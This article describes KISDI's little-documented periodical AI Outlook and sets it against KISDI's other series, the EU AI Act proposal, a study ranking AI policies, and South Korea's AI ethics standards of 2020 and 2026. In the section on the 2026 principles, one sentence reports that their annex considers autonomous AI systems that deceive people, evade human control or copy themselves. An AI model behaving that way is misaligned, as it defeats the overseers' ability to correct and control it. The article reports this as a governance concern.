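# AI Outlook, the Korean periodical on AI policy from the Korea Information Society Development Institute

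## What AI Outlook is and who publishes it

AI Outlook (AI 아웃룩) is a Korean-language periodical on AI policy, ethics and markets. The Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI, 정보통신정책연구원) publishes it. KISDI is a state-funded institute that researches telecommunications, broadcasting and digital technology for South Korean policymakers. It also worked with the Ministry of Science and ICT on the national AI ethics documents.

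AI Outlook reportedly began in about 2020, but no issue, library record, catalogue entry or citation has been found to confirm the date. It is also not known how often it comes out, how its issues are numbered, whether it is free to read or whether it is still published in 2026. KISDI itself and similar periodicals from KISDI and other Korean public bodies are much better documented, and they give some idea of what kind of publication AI Outlook is likely to be.

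### The institute

KISDI opened on 4 February 1985 as the Telecommunications Policy Research Center. It is now based in Jincheon, a county south of Seoul. Its researchers cover telecoms, the internet, broadcasting, radio spectrum, competition in the ICT market, ICT statistics and the postal service. They study AI under the heading of "intelligent informatization", a Korean policy term for digitisation that relies on data and AI.

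In law, KISDI is a government-funded research institute (정부출연연구기관), a separate legal person that the state pays to do research, not a ministry department or a private think tank. This arrangement goes back to a 1998 bill, *정부출연연구기관 등의 설립·운영 및 육성에 관한 법률안*. The Planning and Budget Commission (기획예산위원회), which was then reforming public administration, drafted the bill to bring the country's scattered institutes under a common legal framework. It planned to move 38 institutes into the new system, 26 based on particular statutes and 12 under the general rules of the Civil Act. KISDI's own statute was one of 22 that the commission listed for repeal.

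The reform also settled who would supervise the institutes. The commission wanted them to answer only to the Prime Minister, with research councils in between to plan and evaluate their work and, if necessary, merge or close them. KISDI's council today is the National Research Council for Economics, Humanities and Social Sciences, which also lists as affiliates the Korea Development Institute (KDI), the country's best-known economic policy institute, and the Science and Technology Policy Institute. So the science ministry does not run KISDI, but it commissions work from KISDI and writes policy documents with it. This looser tie still matters because KISDI works in the ministry's own field.

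Under the bill, the institutes are funded by state contributions and "other income", and the government may lend them state property free of charge. By 15 April each year, the Prime Minister sends the councils the criteria for the next year's budget requests, and each council passes them on to its institutes. Each institute then sends its council a budget request and a work plan. The council reviews both and may change them where two institutes are doing much the same work, then sends them to the Prime Minister. Once the national budget is passed, the institute needs the council's approval for its final budget and plan, and for any important change during the year. These terms come from a draft, and later amendments may have changed the details, but the main parts remain in the 2019 version of the Act (Office for Government Policy Coordination, 2019), which has articles on operational resources,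 the approval of budgets and business plans, and the appraisal of institutes.

### KISDI's other series

AI Outlook is one of several KISDI titles, and not the most prominent. In spring 2024 the research council (경제·인문사회연구회) printed a guide to its institutes' periodicals, *국책연구기관 정기간행물 소개* (2024), which lists one periodical for each institute. KISDI's is the *KISDI Premium Report*, a series of in-depth reports on information, communications and broadcasting for experts and policymakers. The series started in 2010 and comes out twelve times a year. Because the guide has only one title per institute, AI Outlook's absence is not evidence that it did not exist or had stopped, but the choice suggests that the *KISDI Premium Report* counted as KISDI's main series in 2024.

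The Premium Report also covered AI well before 2020. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul, and AI quickly became a national topic. A Premium Report that year covered "the shock of AlphaGo" and what AI could and could not do. It appears in the reference list of *4차 산업혁명시대 인공지능 정책의사결정에 대한 탐색적 논의* (Seo, 2019), an academic article on whether AI could make government policy decisions. Another 2016 report covered European Union rules on algorithms and their implications for Korean policy.

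KISDI also publishes *KISDI Perspectives*, a series of short policy analyses that has touched on AI, including one on the EU's proposed AI law. A KISDI text on AI may therefore belong to any of these series, and readers can identify which only from the series name on the cover or in the citation. If the reported starting date is roughly right, the two reports of 2016 could not have been early issues of AI Outlook.

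### AI periodicals at other public institutes

Like KISDI, the Software Policy and Research Institute (SPRi), a public institute for software policy, publishes an AI periodical, the AI Brief. Number 29, *인공지능 최신 동향과 시사점* ("Latest AI trends and their implications"), dated 12 January 2021, is a good example of the format. It consists of four short news digests. Each covers one event from the preceding weeks, lists the main facts in bullet points with a footnote to the original, and ends with a judgement on what the event means, often for government.

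The first digest covers a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, of about 1,000 people in each of 20 countries. Overall, 53% saw the development of AI as a good thing and 33% did not. In South Korea 69% saw it as good, the second-highest of the Asian figures SPRi cites, after Singapore's 72%. SPRi concludes that such attitudes will make it easier for Asian governments to carry out national AI strategies. The second digest introduces DALL·E, OpenAI's program that turns sentences into pictures. SPRi treated it more as a successful use of the language model GPT-3 than as a technical advance, and saw prospects for it in fashion and interior design, a forecast that now looks modest. A third item covers an online debate among 16 AI researchers about the limits of deep learning.

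The last item is the most openly political and concerns the American defence authorisation act for 2021. SPRi estimated that the act would put more than 6 trillion won into AI research over five years, most of it through the National Science Foundation. SPRi concludes from this that its own government should invest boldly in new technology, because the pandemic had left private firms with less to invest and the rivalry between the United States and China was intensifying. It also recommends that the government train AI specialists and help firms pay for computing and data.

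SPRi has continued this kind of work. Its digest of 8 December 2025 had grown to 20 items under four headings: policy and law, companies and industry, technology and research, and workforce and education (SPRi, 2025). The items range from an OECD analysis of AI's effect on the Korean labour market to the release of Google's Gemini 3. The purpose is still largely to give busy officials the month's foreign news in Korean, sorted by topic.

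*IT & Future Strategy*, from the National Information Society Agency (NIA), is a different sort of publication. NIA is the state agency that promotes the use of digital technology in government and society. Its series gives a whole issue to a single theme and looks years ahead. The issue of 25 August 2010, for instance, was about moving beyond the mobile era to the era of AI, at a time when smartphones were still a novelty to many Koreans. Later issues in Seo's reference list include one from 2015 on basing policy on data and one from 2017 that used methods for detecting early signs of change to look for ethical problems in AI. (For another 2017 issue, on government in the age of AI, Seo gives a different agency as the publisher, probably by mistake.)

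Five years after the 2010 issue, the government's Technology Impact Assessment Committee (기술영향평가위원회) met to consider AI, and its members received a collection of readings, the committee's *인공지능 자료집* (2015). NIA's essay from that issue is the first item. This shows that an essay from a state institute's periodical reached a state committee, though the table of contents doesn't show whether the members read it or changed their minds because of it. Crediting AI Outlook with anything similar would require this kind of record.

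NIA also continues to publish on AI in other formats. Its analysts compiled a report on 12 AI and digital trends for 2026 from forecasts by Korean and foreign institutions, and the Korean technology news site Digital Today covered it. The trends include competition over AI infrastructure, agents that work on their own, and AI in machines at industrial sites.

AI Outlook reportedly covers policy, ethics and markets, so it overlaps with both SPRi's digests and NIA's essays. Three public bodies writing about the same technology for much the same readers may look wasteful. The research council is responsible for removing such duplication among its own institutes, but its guide to periodicals includes neither SPRi nor NIA, so it presumably has no authority over them.

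### A state institute on state policy

All these periodicals comment on policies of the government that pays for them. The problem is rather acute for KISDI, because the institute also helps draft the AI policy its staff write about.

On paper, the institutes' independence has strong legal protection. Article 10 of the 기획예산위원회 bill guarantees them independence and autonomy in research and management. Article 10 of the 2019 Act still covers autonomous management, and the Act also has an article on political neutrality, which was not in the bill.

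But the same legislation also gave the government many ways to influence the institutes. Under the bill, the Prime Minister appoints the chair of each research council, and the chair appoints the institutes' heads for three-year terms, after an open competition or on the recommendation of a committee. The accompanying draft decree, 기획예산위원회's *출연(연)법 시행령 입법예고*, reserved up to five of the 15 seats on a council's board for officials. The Prime Minister's policy coordinator and the head of the budget office were to sit on every board, and vice-ministers from the ministries concerned were to take turns in the other three seats. The board could dismiss the head of an institute if an evaluation found that person clearly unfit to manage it. The commission's justification was that heads would have a free hand with organisation, staff and budget, and should answer for the results in return. That is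 reasonable for management, but for research it means that a head who lets staff publish sharp criticism of a ministry may have that ministry's vice-minister on the board that judges the institute's performance.

Staff also have a more personal reason for caution, because under the bill, current and former employees who disclose secrets learned on the job face up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 5 million won. The rule is sensible, since the institutes see policy before it is public. But it may leave the KISDI researchers who know most about a draft policy less free than others to write about it while it can still be changed.

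None of this proves that the institutes keep quiet. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI), which belongs to the same council as KISDI, has studied the law that governs them both. Its *Research of Improvement of Legislations for Development of Government-Funded Research institutes* points to growing public demand for fairness and participation in policymaking, and to new calls on the institutes from the National Assembly, local governments and civil society. So a state institute can at least research improvements to the law it works under. Open criticism of a minister's flagship programme would be a harder test of whether an institute can speak freely. SPRi's January 2021 call for more public spending on AI does not pass that test, because few technology ministries object to such advice.

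Korean institutes usually deal with the problem with a disclaimer. KDI's *지식공유 Brief* (2026), a periodical on development cooperation, carries a notice on its first page that the contents are the authors' personal opinions and not KDI's official view. One of the articles, on ethical principles for AI, is by a researcher from another state institute, so the notice lets KDI publish outsiders without adopting their views. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state technology laboratory, uses nearly the same wording in *AI시대 미디어의 새로운 기능과 역할*, a report on media and AI by 이, 유 and 안 (2025).

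When a ministry has paid for the work, the notice separates the researchers' views from the ministry's instead. *2024년 국내외 인공지능 산업 동향 연구* (이, 유 and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the AI industry financed by the science ministry's ICT promotion fund, opens with a statement that its contents are the researchers' views and may differ from the ministry's official position.

Such a notice lets authors go further than their employer or funder would, and lets the employer or funder disown their views afterwards. Anyone who quotes a signed article under such a notice as "the position of KISDI" or "the position of the Korean government" has misread it. But the notice applies only to opinions, not to who chose the subject, who paid, or which criticisms an author left out before an editor saw the text.

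Some state periodicals work more closely with the government. KDI founded the monthly *나라경제* ("the nation's economy") with 16 economic ministries in December 1990, and in it officials explain their own policies to the public, alongside outside experts.

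## What it covers and who writes it

No article from AI Outlook is available, so its authors are unknown. KISDI's researchers have written about AI policy, ethics and markets in the institute's other series and in an academic journal. That work gives some idea of the expertise available to AI Outlook's editors, but not of what they published.

### KISDI's researchers on AI

Lee Kyung-sun (이경선), a research fellow in KISDI's digital economy and society division, wrote *EU 인공지능 규제안의 주요 내용과 시사점* (2021) ("The EU's AI regulation proposal: main contents and implications"), an issue of KISDI Perspectives. A list at the back of the issue gives the 12 papers the series ran from January to April 2021. Two have AI in their titles. Cho Seong-eun (조성은) wrote one on AI as a social policy issue, and Shim Hong-jin (심홍진) wrote the other on AI curation and how people use streaming services. The other ten cover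 subjects such as net neutrality, British telephone prices and broadcasting in Turkey, so AI was still a fairly minor topic for the series.

On ethics, the institute could draw on Moon A-ram (문아람), who was a research fellow in its digital society strategy office in 2024. In June that year, Moon was one of two discussants when the philosopher Lee Sang-wook presented a draft on how South Korea was carrying out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. In the final text, an issue brief for the Korean National Commission for UNESCO, Lee Sang-wook (2024) thanks both discussants for greatly improving the section on international governance. G. Choi wrote about AI for KISDI earlier, in the 2016 Premium Report on AlphaGo that Seo cites.

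KISDI also had a series called AI Trend Watch. Its sixth issue, from 2021, included an article by Yun Seong-uk (윤성욱) on machine learning in marketing research. Only the publisher and the similar name connect the two series, though the article's topic sounds close to what AI Outlook reportedly covers under "markets".

### Foreign regulation: the EU's proposed AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal for an AI Act on 21 April 2021, and Lee Kyung-sun's paper followed 13 days later. Most of the paper's 12 pages summarise the proposal in Korean. Lee considered the proposal important because it was the first AI bill with binding legal force and would probably become a model for AI rules worldwide.

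The bill defined AI as software that uses certain techniques (machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, or statistics) to produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. It sorted AI systems by risk, based on their purpose, how much people used them, how they could affect people's health, safety and basic rights, and whether the harm was reversible.

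The Commission wanted to ban four uses of AI that it considered an unacceptable risk. The ban would stop anyone from manipulating people's behaviour with techniques that work below the level of awareness, or from exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. It would also stop public authorities from scoring citizens' trustworthiness, and police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public places, except in cases such as a search for crime victims or an imminent threat.

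High-risk systems were legal if their suppliers met certain requirements. Some were safety components of products that already needed an outside check, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The others were stand-alone systems used in one of eight fields: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as welfare and credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts. Suppliers had to manage risks, maintain data quality, keep technical documents and logs, inform users, allow for human oversight, and make their systems accurate and secure. Before selling a system, they also had to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements.

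For all other systems, the Commission relied mostly on voluntary codes of conduct. But it wanted people to know when they were dealing with a chatbot, a deepfake, or a system that reads emotions or classifies people by biometric data.

Importers, distributors and professional users also had duties. A company that sold a high-risk system under its own name, or substantially modified one already on the market, took on the supplier's duties. The most important rule for Korean companies was probably that the law would apply to suppliers outside the EU if anyone used their system's output inside it. The maximum fine for a banned use or a breach of the data rules was €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was greater. It was €20 million or 4% for most other breaches, and €10 million or 2% for giving the authorities false or misleading information.

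Lee calls this approach "balanced and proportionate", which is the Commission's own phrase. The reasoning is that the law applies only where there is a concrete reason for it, and requires the minimum necessary, with stricter requirements as the risk rises. It also sets principles and lets companies decide how to meet them, and the Commission can add new systems to the high-risk list as technology changes. Small companies would get lower assessment fees and priority access to "regulatory sandboxes", where firms test new systems under official supervision for a limited time before launch.

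Lee reports critics who thought the bill did not live up to this description, but does not examine whether they were right. DigitalEurope, an association of technology companies, liked the idea of regulating by risk but feared the burden on start-ups. Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, objected that conformity assessment suits physical goods better than software, since an urgent security patch cannot wait weeks for approval. The EU's data protection supervisor, by contrast, regretted that the bill did not ban remote biometric identification in public places altogether. European Digital Rights, a campaign group, thought the bill's vague wording left room for mass surveillance. Lee also mentions the view that the EU, behind the United States and China in the technology, hoped to gain influence by writing the rules.

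Lee's paper ends with brief advice to South Korea. Lee wanted the government to keep watching the EU and help Korean AI companies prepare for such rules. It should also begin serious discussion of rules at home, partly because of Iruda, a Korean chatbot that had gone offline amid public controversy 20 days after its launch. (South Korea's data protection regulator had announced penalties against its developer, Scatter Lab, six days before Lee's paper.) The rules should protect safety and basic rights while letting people benefit from AI. Lee admitted that this is hard in practice, as the dispute over the EU bill showed, and therefore recommended thorough consultation with all the groups concerned.

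Lee's most useful recommendation is to keep collecting concrete evidence of AI's benefits and harms, so that regulation can be based on it. Lee points out that there was still very little such evidence, and wanted the debate to continue while it was collected. The paper needed more evidence too. It doesn't estimate how many Korean companies sell AI in Europe or what compliance would cost them, and all six of its references are European or American. These gaps are forgivable because the paper was written in less than two weeks.

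The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, according to a presentation by South Korea's AI safety institute, Korea AISI (2025). By then, the Act's definition of AI had changed from one based on a list of techniques to one covering machine-based systems that work with varying degrees of autonomy. Lee Sang-wook notes that EU lawmakers had also added a category for generative AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

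The EU's high-risk AI rules, which take up much of Lee Kyung-sun's paper, have not yet taken effect. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). The amendment also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026, so Korean companies had to deal with a general AI law at home well before the EU's high-risk rules.

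### Industry: which policies should come first

Another KISDI researcher, Han Eunyoung, was more concerned that Korean companies hardly used AI at all. Han's academic article *The Application of Delphi-AHP Method in the Priority of Policies* (2021) starts from a KDI survey of late 2020, in which only 3.6% of companies with 20 or more employees had adopted AI. The government's 2019 national AI strategy contained 100 tasks but did not make clear which should come first, so Han asked experts to rank the policies and to say which industries most needed AI.

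The study combines two methods, Delphi and the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised Delphi in the 1950s. A panel of experts answers a series of questionnaires, each building on the answers to the one before. Thomas Saaty introduced AHP in 1977. Experts compare options two at a time, which is easier for them than ranking a long list, and the researcher calculates a numerical weight for each option from their answers.

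Han approached 67 experts, of whom 30 completed the study: nine from industry, 11 from universities and ten from research institutes. Ten of the 30 also advised the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution. In the first round, in November 2020, the panelists proposed policies in their own words. Three specialists then merged similar answers and dropped minority opinions. In the second round, the panelists rated the importance of the remaining policies on a five-point scale, and Han kept the 22 that scored above average. The three specialists sorted these into social, technological, economic, environmental and political categories.

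In early December, the experts compared the categories with each other and then the policies within each category, once for importance and once for urgency. Han discarded answers that were too inconsistent, as when someone prefers A to B and B to C but C to A. Technological policies scored well above the others on both measures.

| Category | Number of policies | Weight for importance | Weight for urgency |
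|---|---|---|---|
| Technological | 5 | 0.312 | 0.303 |
| Economic | 4 | 0.216 | 0.213 |
| Political | 6 | 0.196 | 0.188 |
| Environmental | 4 | 0.166 | 0.171 |
| Social | 3 | 0.111 | 0.125 |

To get a policy's overall weight, Han multiplied its weight within its category by the category's weight. The experts also compared importance with urgency, giving importance a weight of 0.606 and urgency 0.394. Training and attracting AI talent, for example, scored 0.081 for importance and 0.078 for urgency, so its final score was 0.606 × 0.081 + 0.394 × 0.078, or about 0.080.

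That was the highest score. Building and sharing good datasets came second with 0.074, and investment in next-generation and basic AI research came third with 0.072. AI built on data from particular industries came fourth for importance but third for urgency, ahead of research investment. Supplying data that private companies want came fifth on both measures. Establishing AI ethics came last, just below improving the law in each field.

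The order at the top of this list is less certain than scores to three decimal places make it look. With only 30 experts, second and third place could easily have been reversed. The categories also affect the result, because each category's weight is divided among its policies. The six political policies average 0.033 for importance, and the five technological ones 0.062. A policy could therefore have ranked higher or lower if the specialists had put it in a different category. Han concedes that other people might have classified the policies differently, but does not calculate how much that would change the ranking.

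The make-up of the panel may also have mattered, because 21 of the 30 experts worked at universities and research institutes, which would probably receive much of any new money for training and research. Han did not compare their answers with those from industry, and lists this as a limitation. Han also suggests asking the people who make and carry out policy, who may see things differently.

Each expert chose three of ten industries for ease of adoption, three for need and three for urgency. Manufacturing came first for ease of adoption, because factories already collect data systematically and raise fewer privacy problems. Healthcare came first for both need and urgency, which Han attributes to the pandemic. The public services and safety sector also ranked high on both. Han recommends starting with these three sectors, collecting successful examples and then extending AI to others. The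 case for manufacturing looks the most likely to last, because it depends less on the emergency of 2020.

Ethics ranked low in the comparisons the experts made in early December 2020, although the science ministry and KISDI announced the 2020 Ethics Standards on the 23rd of that month, according to the ministry's press release. Han says that ethics still matters, and suggests that it ranked low because reaching agreement in society takes so much time and money. A simpler explanation is that the experts had to judge each policy by how much it would help to spread the use of AI, which a set of ethical rules does not obviously do. Their answers are therefore weak evidence that they thought ethics unimportant in general.

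Han nevertheless concludes that the government should begin with talent, data and research, partly because these cause less social and political controversy. Han submitted the article on 21 May 2021, less than three weeks after Lee Kyung-sun had called for serious discussion of AI regulation. KISDI's researchers were giving the government different advice about how soon to take up regulation.

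## KISDI's part in Korea's AI ethics rules, and what can be credited to AI Outlook

Since 2019, KISDI has jointly released three sets of AI ethics rules, one with South Korea's broadcasting and telecoms regulator and two with the science ministry. Even good evidence that KISDI influenced these rules does not show that AI Outlook did, because an institute can influence policy through commissioned research, meetings with officials or running a public consultation, none of which requires officials to read its periodicals.

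### What would count as evidence

Four kinds of evidence could connect a periodical to a policy: a citation in an official document, an author who also worked on the policy, shared wording, and timing.

A citation is the most direct evidence of AI Outlook's influence. It proves that the drafters knew the article, but not that the article changed what they wrote. A missing citation means little here, because neither the 2020 Ethics Standards nor the 2026 Ethics Principles cites any research.

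If someone who wrote for AI Outlook also helped draft the rules, they could easily have brought ideas from the periodical into the rules. The influence could also have run the other way, since people who work on a policy also write articles to explain it once it is settled, as officials do in KDI's monthly.

Wording shared with AI Outlook is good evidence of its influence only if the phrase is unusual and AI Outlook used it first. "Human dignity" and "transparency" are too common to count. *The Threat of AI and Our Response*, by Hwang and Park, compared seven AI ethics charters from South Korea alone. Two Korean texts may also match only because both borrowed from the OECD or the EU.

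Timing is the weakest of the four. An article has to come before a policy to influence it, so dates can rule out influence but cannot prove it.

### The 2019 principles and the 2020 Ethics Standards

In November 2019 the Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, announced AI ethics principles jointly with KISDI. The law firm Shin & Kim told its clients about them in *Korean Government Announces Guidelines to Promote Ethical AI Development* (2019). A year later Shin & Kim described the 2020 Ethics Standards as the next step. The science ministry had become the government partner by then, and KISDI was the only body named on both documents. This suggests that the government valued KISDI's experience, or perhaps just that KISDI was the usual institute for such work.

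In the national AI strategy of December 2019, the ministry committed to writing ethics standards. According to the ministry's press release, a research group of AI and ethics specialists began in April 2020 by analysing the main Korean and foreign principles. The group related them to ethical theory and wrote a draft, on which academics, companies and civic groups commented over three months. The ministry and KISDI published the draft on 27 November and held a public hearing on 7 December. Jo reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines* that citizens could email comments to KISDI until 15 December. The final version followed on 23 December, at a meeting of the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

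The standards have one supreme value, "humanity" (인간성), meaning that AI should be useful to people without damaging human character. Three principles serve this value: human dignity, the common good of society, and the use of technology for its proper purpose. The standards also set ten requirements under these principles: human rights, privacy, respect for diversity, avoidance of harm, public benefit, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency. Some requirements, such as transparency, are fairly concrete: a provider should tell people in advance how a product uses AI and what risks it may bring. Solidarity, which includes good relations between social groups and consideration for future generations, would be much harder to check.

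The third principle changed between the draft and the final text. In Shin & Kim's summary of the draft, the purpose of AI depended on what its user intended. In the final text, AI's purpose is to be a tool that human life needs, and the means of achieving that purpose must also be ethical. This is an improvement, since an AI used for fraud may also serve its user's intentions. It is unknown whether the change came from the hearing, the emails or the drafters themselves.

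It is also unclear how much of the text KISDI contributed. The press release does not name the research group's members, and *Human-Centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics*, an entry in the OECD's AI policy database, lists only the science ministry as the responsible body. KISDI's role is clearer in the follow-up. At a seminar on 2 February 2021, Moon Jung-wook, who directed KISDI's centre for policy on the intelligent information society, was to present the standards and the year's main tasks. Lee Ho-young, also of KISDI, was to chair the discussion, according to Koo, in *Seeking Human-Centered AI*.

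### A test of timing: the 2021 strategy

Lee Kyung-sun's paper on the EU's proposed AI law is a good test of the timing criterion. The South Korean government issued a strategy for trustworthy AI, *신뢰할 수 있는 인공지능 실현 전략(안)* (2021), on 13 May 2021, nine days after the paper. Their subjects overlap a good deal. The strategy summarises the EU's risk categories and the duties of suppliers, and includes a plan to define high-risk AI in South Korea and require companies to tell users about it before providing a service. From the dates and topics alone, the government could appear to have acted on Lee's advice.

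Other details make this less likely. The officials who wrote the strategy cited the EU proposal itself, so they did not need Lee's summary to know about it. The strategy also took longer than nine days to prepare. The officials took much of its legal programme from a roadmap of 30 tasks that the government had drawn up in December 2020, and its 45 billion won for research on explainable AI from 2022 to 2026 had already passed a preliminary feasibility review.

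The division of work supports the same conclusion. KISDI was to put the ethics standards into practice and support checklists and ethics education. NIA was to define high-risk AI, the main subject of Lee's paper, and SPRi was to follow policy developments in South Korea and abroad. An official could still have read Lee's paper and changed a sentence or two, but the dates cannot show that anyone did.

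The strategy is better evidence of KISDI's own role because the government gave the institute a continuing part in carrying out the ethics standards, which is a stronger influence than publishing an article at the right time.

### The 2026 Ethics Principles

The ministry and KISDI began revising the standards in December 2025. On 13 March 2026 the ministry formally launched an expert panel with KISDI, and the panel's members agreed that the country needed new principles, Digital Today reported. The panel had a nine-member committee to discuss the main questions and an eight-member working group to write the draft. After seven meetings, the ministry and KISDI published the draft on 28 May and took comments until 8 July, according to Digital Today. They presented a revised draft at a seminar in Seoul on 14 August. The final text is dated 21 August, and the ministry and KISDI announced it on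 24 August, after a meeting of science and technology ministers approved it. The ministry had hoped to finish by June.

Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026) reports 153 comments from industry, civil society, academics and the public. The structure of the principles changed considerably after the May draft.

| | 2020 Ethics Standards | Draft of May 2026 | 2026 Ethics Principles |
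|---|---|---|---|
| Main values or principles | Human dignity; common good; proper purpose of technology | Human dignity; common good; trustworthiness of technology | Human dignity; common good; sustainability of humanity |
| More detailed rules | Human rights; privacy; diversity; avoidance of harm; public benefit; solidarity; data management; accountability; safety; transparency | Human autonomy; privacy; fairness and inclusiveness; sustainability; safety; transparency | Human-centredness; privacy; fairness and inclusiveness; accountability; safety; reliability; transparency |

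Accountability was in the 2020 text, was missing as a separate principle from the May draft, and had returned by August. Sustainability moved up to become one of the three values, while trustworthiness moved down and more or less became reliability. It is not clear which comments led to these changes.

Human dignity and the common good have remained as principles since 2020, and the principles are still not ranked. Under both texts, when two principles conflict, people should discuss the case and look for a balance. This leaves room for judgement but gives little help to a hospital that must choose, for example, between patients' privacy and a more accurate diagnostic system.

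The 2026 Ethics Principles are much more detailed about who should do what. The seven principles contain 20 statements, and an annex explains each one and lists separate roles for providers, users, and government and society. Money Today presented users' responsibility as a notable feature. The 2020 Ethics Standards already applied to users, but the 2026 principles give them specific responsibilities. Users should check AI output before relying on it, keep other people's private conversations and photographs out of AI systems where this would violate their privacy, and tell others when they share something made with AI if the context calls for it.

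The new text also reflects changes in the technology. The 2020 drafters wanted users to be able to control a system when it made an obvious error. The 2026 drafters accepted that people can no longer supervise every step an AI system takes, and recommended defining its tasks and permissions, monitoring it, and keeping a way to restrict or stop it. The 2020 appendix explicitly did not assume "strong AI", meaning AI that is conscious and can really think and act for itself. The 2026 annex includes the possibility that more autonomous systems will deliberately deceive people, evade human control or copy themselves. An AI system would not need to be conscious to do these things, so the two positions are compatible, but the two groups of drafters were clearly worried about different kinds of AI.

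### How the principles relate to the AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, according to a report on AI in South Korea by the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute. The 2020 Ethics Standards came from a government strategy, whereas the government made the 2026 Ethics Principles under Article 27 of the Act. The Principles take their definitions of AI and of an AI system from Article 2.

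This gives the principles a higher status but not legal force. They remain a soft norm, a published rule of conduct that people are asked to follow, with no legal penalty if they don't. They do not replace any law, and ignoring them does not by itself break the AI Basic Act. The Act also has its own basic principles in Article 3 (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), so a company has to distinguish those from the principles made under the Act.

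The new status may change how the ethics principles relate to other official guidelines. Ministries had been issuing their own guidelines, and companies and agencies could no longer tell how these fitted together, so the science ministry and KISDI wanted an overall framework. The interior ministry, for example, had adopted six principles for the public sector in November 2025, according to Financial News' *Government Establishes Six Principles of AI Ethics for the Public Sector* (2025). The 2026 Ethics Principles are now supposed to be the foundation for guidelines in each field. There are no penalties, so this depends on whether the other ministries are willing to revise the guidelines they have already published.

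### Voluntary rules or binding ones

The ministry's main argument for soft norms is that they can make further regulation unnecessary. Choi Woo-seok, a section chief responsible for AI safety and trust, said at the August seminar that the better people comply voluntarily, the less need there will be for new rules, according to Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* (2026). In 2020 the ministry had also argued that a voluntary norm respects companies' autonomy, encourages innovation and adapts easily as technology changes. This flexibility is an advantage, since the government could revise the whole text in about nine months, while the EU has taken years over its AI law.

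Kim Kyung-man, a director in the ministry's AI division, made the weaker argument at the seminar that society needs standards everyone can agree on before it makes laws. The AI Basic Act had already been in force for almost seven months, so this argument works only for questions that the Act leaves open.

Kim Kyung-hoon, AI safety leader at the large Korean internet company Kakao, objected to including training data disclosure under transparency. Lawmakers had not settled the matter, and Kim feared that the ethics principles would influence any eventual law. Under the final annex, providers should still give necessary information about the source and use of copyrighted or otherwise protected material. The government answered with a general statement in the same document that the annex creates no new duties.

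That doesn't address Kakao's concern, which was about future legislation. At the same seminar, Lee Ju-hee, a member of the National Assembly, promised to support the principles through legislation. Voluntary rules that lawmakers intend to back with statutes are hardly a substitute for regulation, so companies have good reason to argue over the wording now.

Other people in the industry expect the principles to have little effect. One official told the Korea Times that companies developing AI have to do most of these things anyway. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI, data and policy at Gachon University, called the principles a declaration of values with no sanctions and wanted companies to write more concrete codes for particular services. Both comments appear in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026). The wording supports this criticism, since in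 eight of the 20 statements all or part of the commitment is only to "make an effort" (노력한다).

The case for binding rights is clearest when AI harms someone who did not choose to use it. Under the 2026 annex, a job applicant rejected by an employer's AI system should be able to learn the main reasons and, where necessary, object or ask for a review. But a court can't make the employer comply unless a statute gives the applicant the same rights. The government recognized this problem in its 2021 strategy, where it noted that EU data protection law already gave people rights to refuse automated decisions, have them explained and contest them. It left these rights for high-risk AI to medium- and long-term review, while a separate amendment to Korea's data protection law was to cover automated decisions.

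The Iruda case also shows the limits of voluntary norms. The chatbot, developed by a start-up with 5 billion won from SoftBank, came out in December 2020, the same month as the 2020 Ethics Standards. The penalties came from a regulator with legal powers. In its 2021 strategy, the government drew the milder conclusion that small firms need help because they lack the staff and money to write and follow their own ethics rules. That may be true, but help alone does nothing for people whose data a company has already misused.

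In a December 2020 survey included in the strategy, respondents generally thought that AI needed government regulation to develop safely and did not think that regulation held the technology back. Only 55 of 456 people would have let AI make an important personal decision for them.

People who lose a job or a loan need rights they can enforce, while soft norms seem best suited to matters that are hard to define in law, such as excessive reliance on AI. The usual objection is that heavy rules could still discourage useful products. Financial News' *AI Ethics Announcement* (2026), an editorial on the new principles, says in its headline that regulation "must not stifle innovation". The Goethe-Institut cautions that passing a law does not by itself secure public trust. Neither point is a reason to leave an applicant without a remedy.

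For now, the ministry plans to publish explanations based on real cases, checklists for each sector and teaching materials. It also promised checklists and an education programme in 2020. The new materials will make the principles easier to follow, but they add no way to enforce them.

### Applying the four criteria to AI Outlook

KISDI's part in these rules is well documented. It is less certain how many of the ideas came from its researchers, because panels of outside experts also took part and other ministers approved the ministry's final text.

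There is no comparable record for AI Outlook, and no official document is known to cite it. Scholars do cite work from KISDI's other series, including Lee's paper and Yun Seong-uk's article in AI Trend Watch.

Checking whether AI Outlook and the official texts share authors requires the names of the periodical's contributors, which are not available. The first to look for would be Moon Jung-wook and Lee Ho-young, who both had public roles in the follow-up to the 2020 Ethics Standards. An article by either would establish a personal link, and one published before the November 2020 draft would be especially interesting. The wording cannot be compared either, because no AI Outlook article is available to compare with the official texts.

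If AI Outlook did begin in about 2020, it came too late to influence the principles of November 2019. It could have influenced the 2020 Ethics Standards only if an issue appeared before or during the drafting that year, and it is not known whether one did. It could have influenced the 2021 strategy and the 2026 Ethics Principles, but so could anything else published on AI in South Korea in 2020.

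There is no evidence that AI Outlook shaped Korean AI governance, but too little is known about the periodical to rule it out. One dated issue with signed articles would make it possible to check authors, wording and timing.
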